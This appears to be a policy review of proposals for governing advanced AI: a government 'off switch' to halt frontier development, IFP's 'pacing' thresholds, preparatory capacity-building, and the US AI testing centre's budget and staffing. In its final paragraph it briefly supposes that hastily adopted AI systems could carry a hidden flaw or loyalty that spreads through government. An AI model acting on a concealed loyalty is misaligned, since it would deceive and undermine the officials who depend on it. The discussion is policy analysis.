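Stopping one company's product is much easier than stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI call on governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous development everywhere. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, check what large data centres use them for, protect the weights of existing models and agree on which work is too dangerous. Once the switch exists, Barnett and Scher favour using it to halt frontier development.

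IFP thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own labs today by threatening legal action, but the limits could put those labs behind Chinese competitors. An international halt would need ways to verify compliance, and IFP proposes building a fully verifiable data centre to develop them. A halt would also leave existing models in place, and governments would have to agree on when to end it.

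A more serious objection is that a president could use the off switch to punish or favour particular companies, a danger that Conner already sees in the White House's reviews. Time limits, written reasons and quick court review would reduce that danger. It would remain even without an off switch, because a frightened government would still use whatever powers it could find, as the Commerce Department did in June.

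IFP prefers a narrower measure it calls "pacing". Officials and labs would agree on thresholds for risky automated research. A lab that crossed one would move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to serving customers. This would cost companies much less than a halt, so they might accept it earlier. But it would be harder to check, because an inspector can more easily see whether a data centre is running than what kind of research it is doing.

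### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments can prepare for transformative AI without first agreeing on how dangerous it is. They assume that such AI could arrive within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They also assume that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, that it will eventually need some governance, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. They therefore recommend that governments collect information, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models, help secure model weights, and write definitions that officials can update quickly. They also recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary.

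The proposal appeals to people who disagree about most other things, and it is cheap. For example, IFP wants to raise the budget of the government's testing centre from $10 million to $84 million a year. The extra $74 million would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by three-quarters of a percentage point.

Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing, which they also include. An agency with new powers may also use them sooner than its designers intended. The most serious problem is timing. If institutions take years to build and AI can replace human researchers in 2027, a government that starts now will have only part of the capacity in time. It should begin with what it can finish in months, such as contact lists, agreed triggers and secure channels for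 warnings, and build the ideal agency later.

### The testing centre and the government's own AI

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the obvious place to build that capacity. Rasser counted about 30 employees there in July, while IFP recommends 184. Even so, the center had carried out more than 40 evaluations and had agreements to test models from five leading labs before release.

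The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the acting director also runs the centre's parent institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

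The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). IFP had wanted the centre to have a direct line to a senior official, and the move could speed up decisions after a worrying test result. But the centre has stopped publishing its findings, so if political staff softened a warning before the president saw it, outsiders would have no published version to compare it with.

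Officials will also need their own AI to follow events that move at AI speed. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, the rate IFP uses, a department's year-old models could handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models could. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, the figure would be about a tenth. Vaintrob blames slow adoption on old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules, a shortage of technical staff and managers who gain little by taking a risk.

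Agencies that are slow to adopt AI now might rush in a crisis to install barely tested systems from the companies they are supposed to oversee. A hidden flaw or loyalty in one of those systems could then spread through the government during the crisis. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow. Security clearances often take months, so the government would have to choose and vet the experts in advance.
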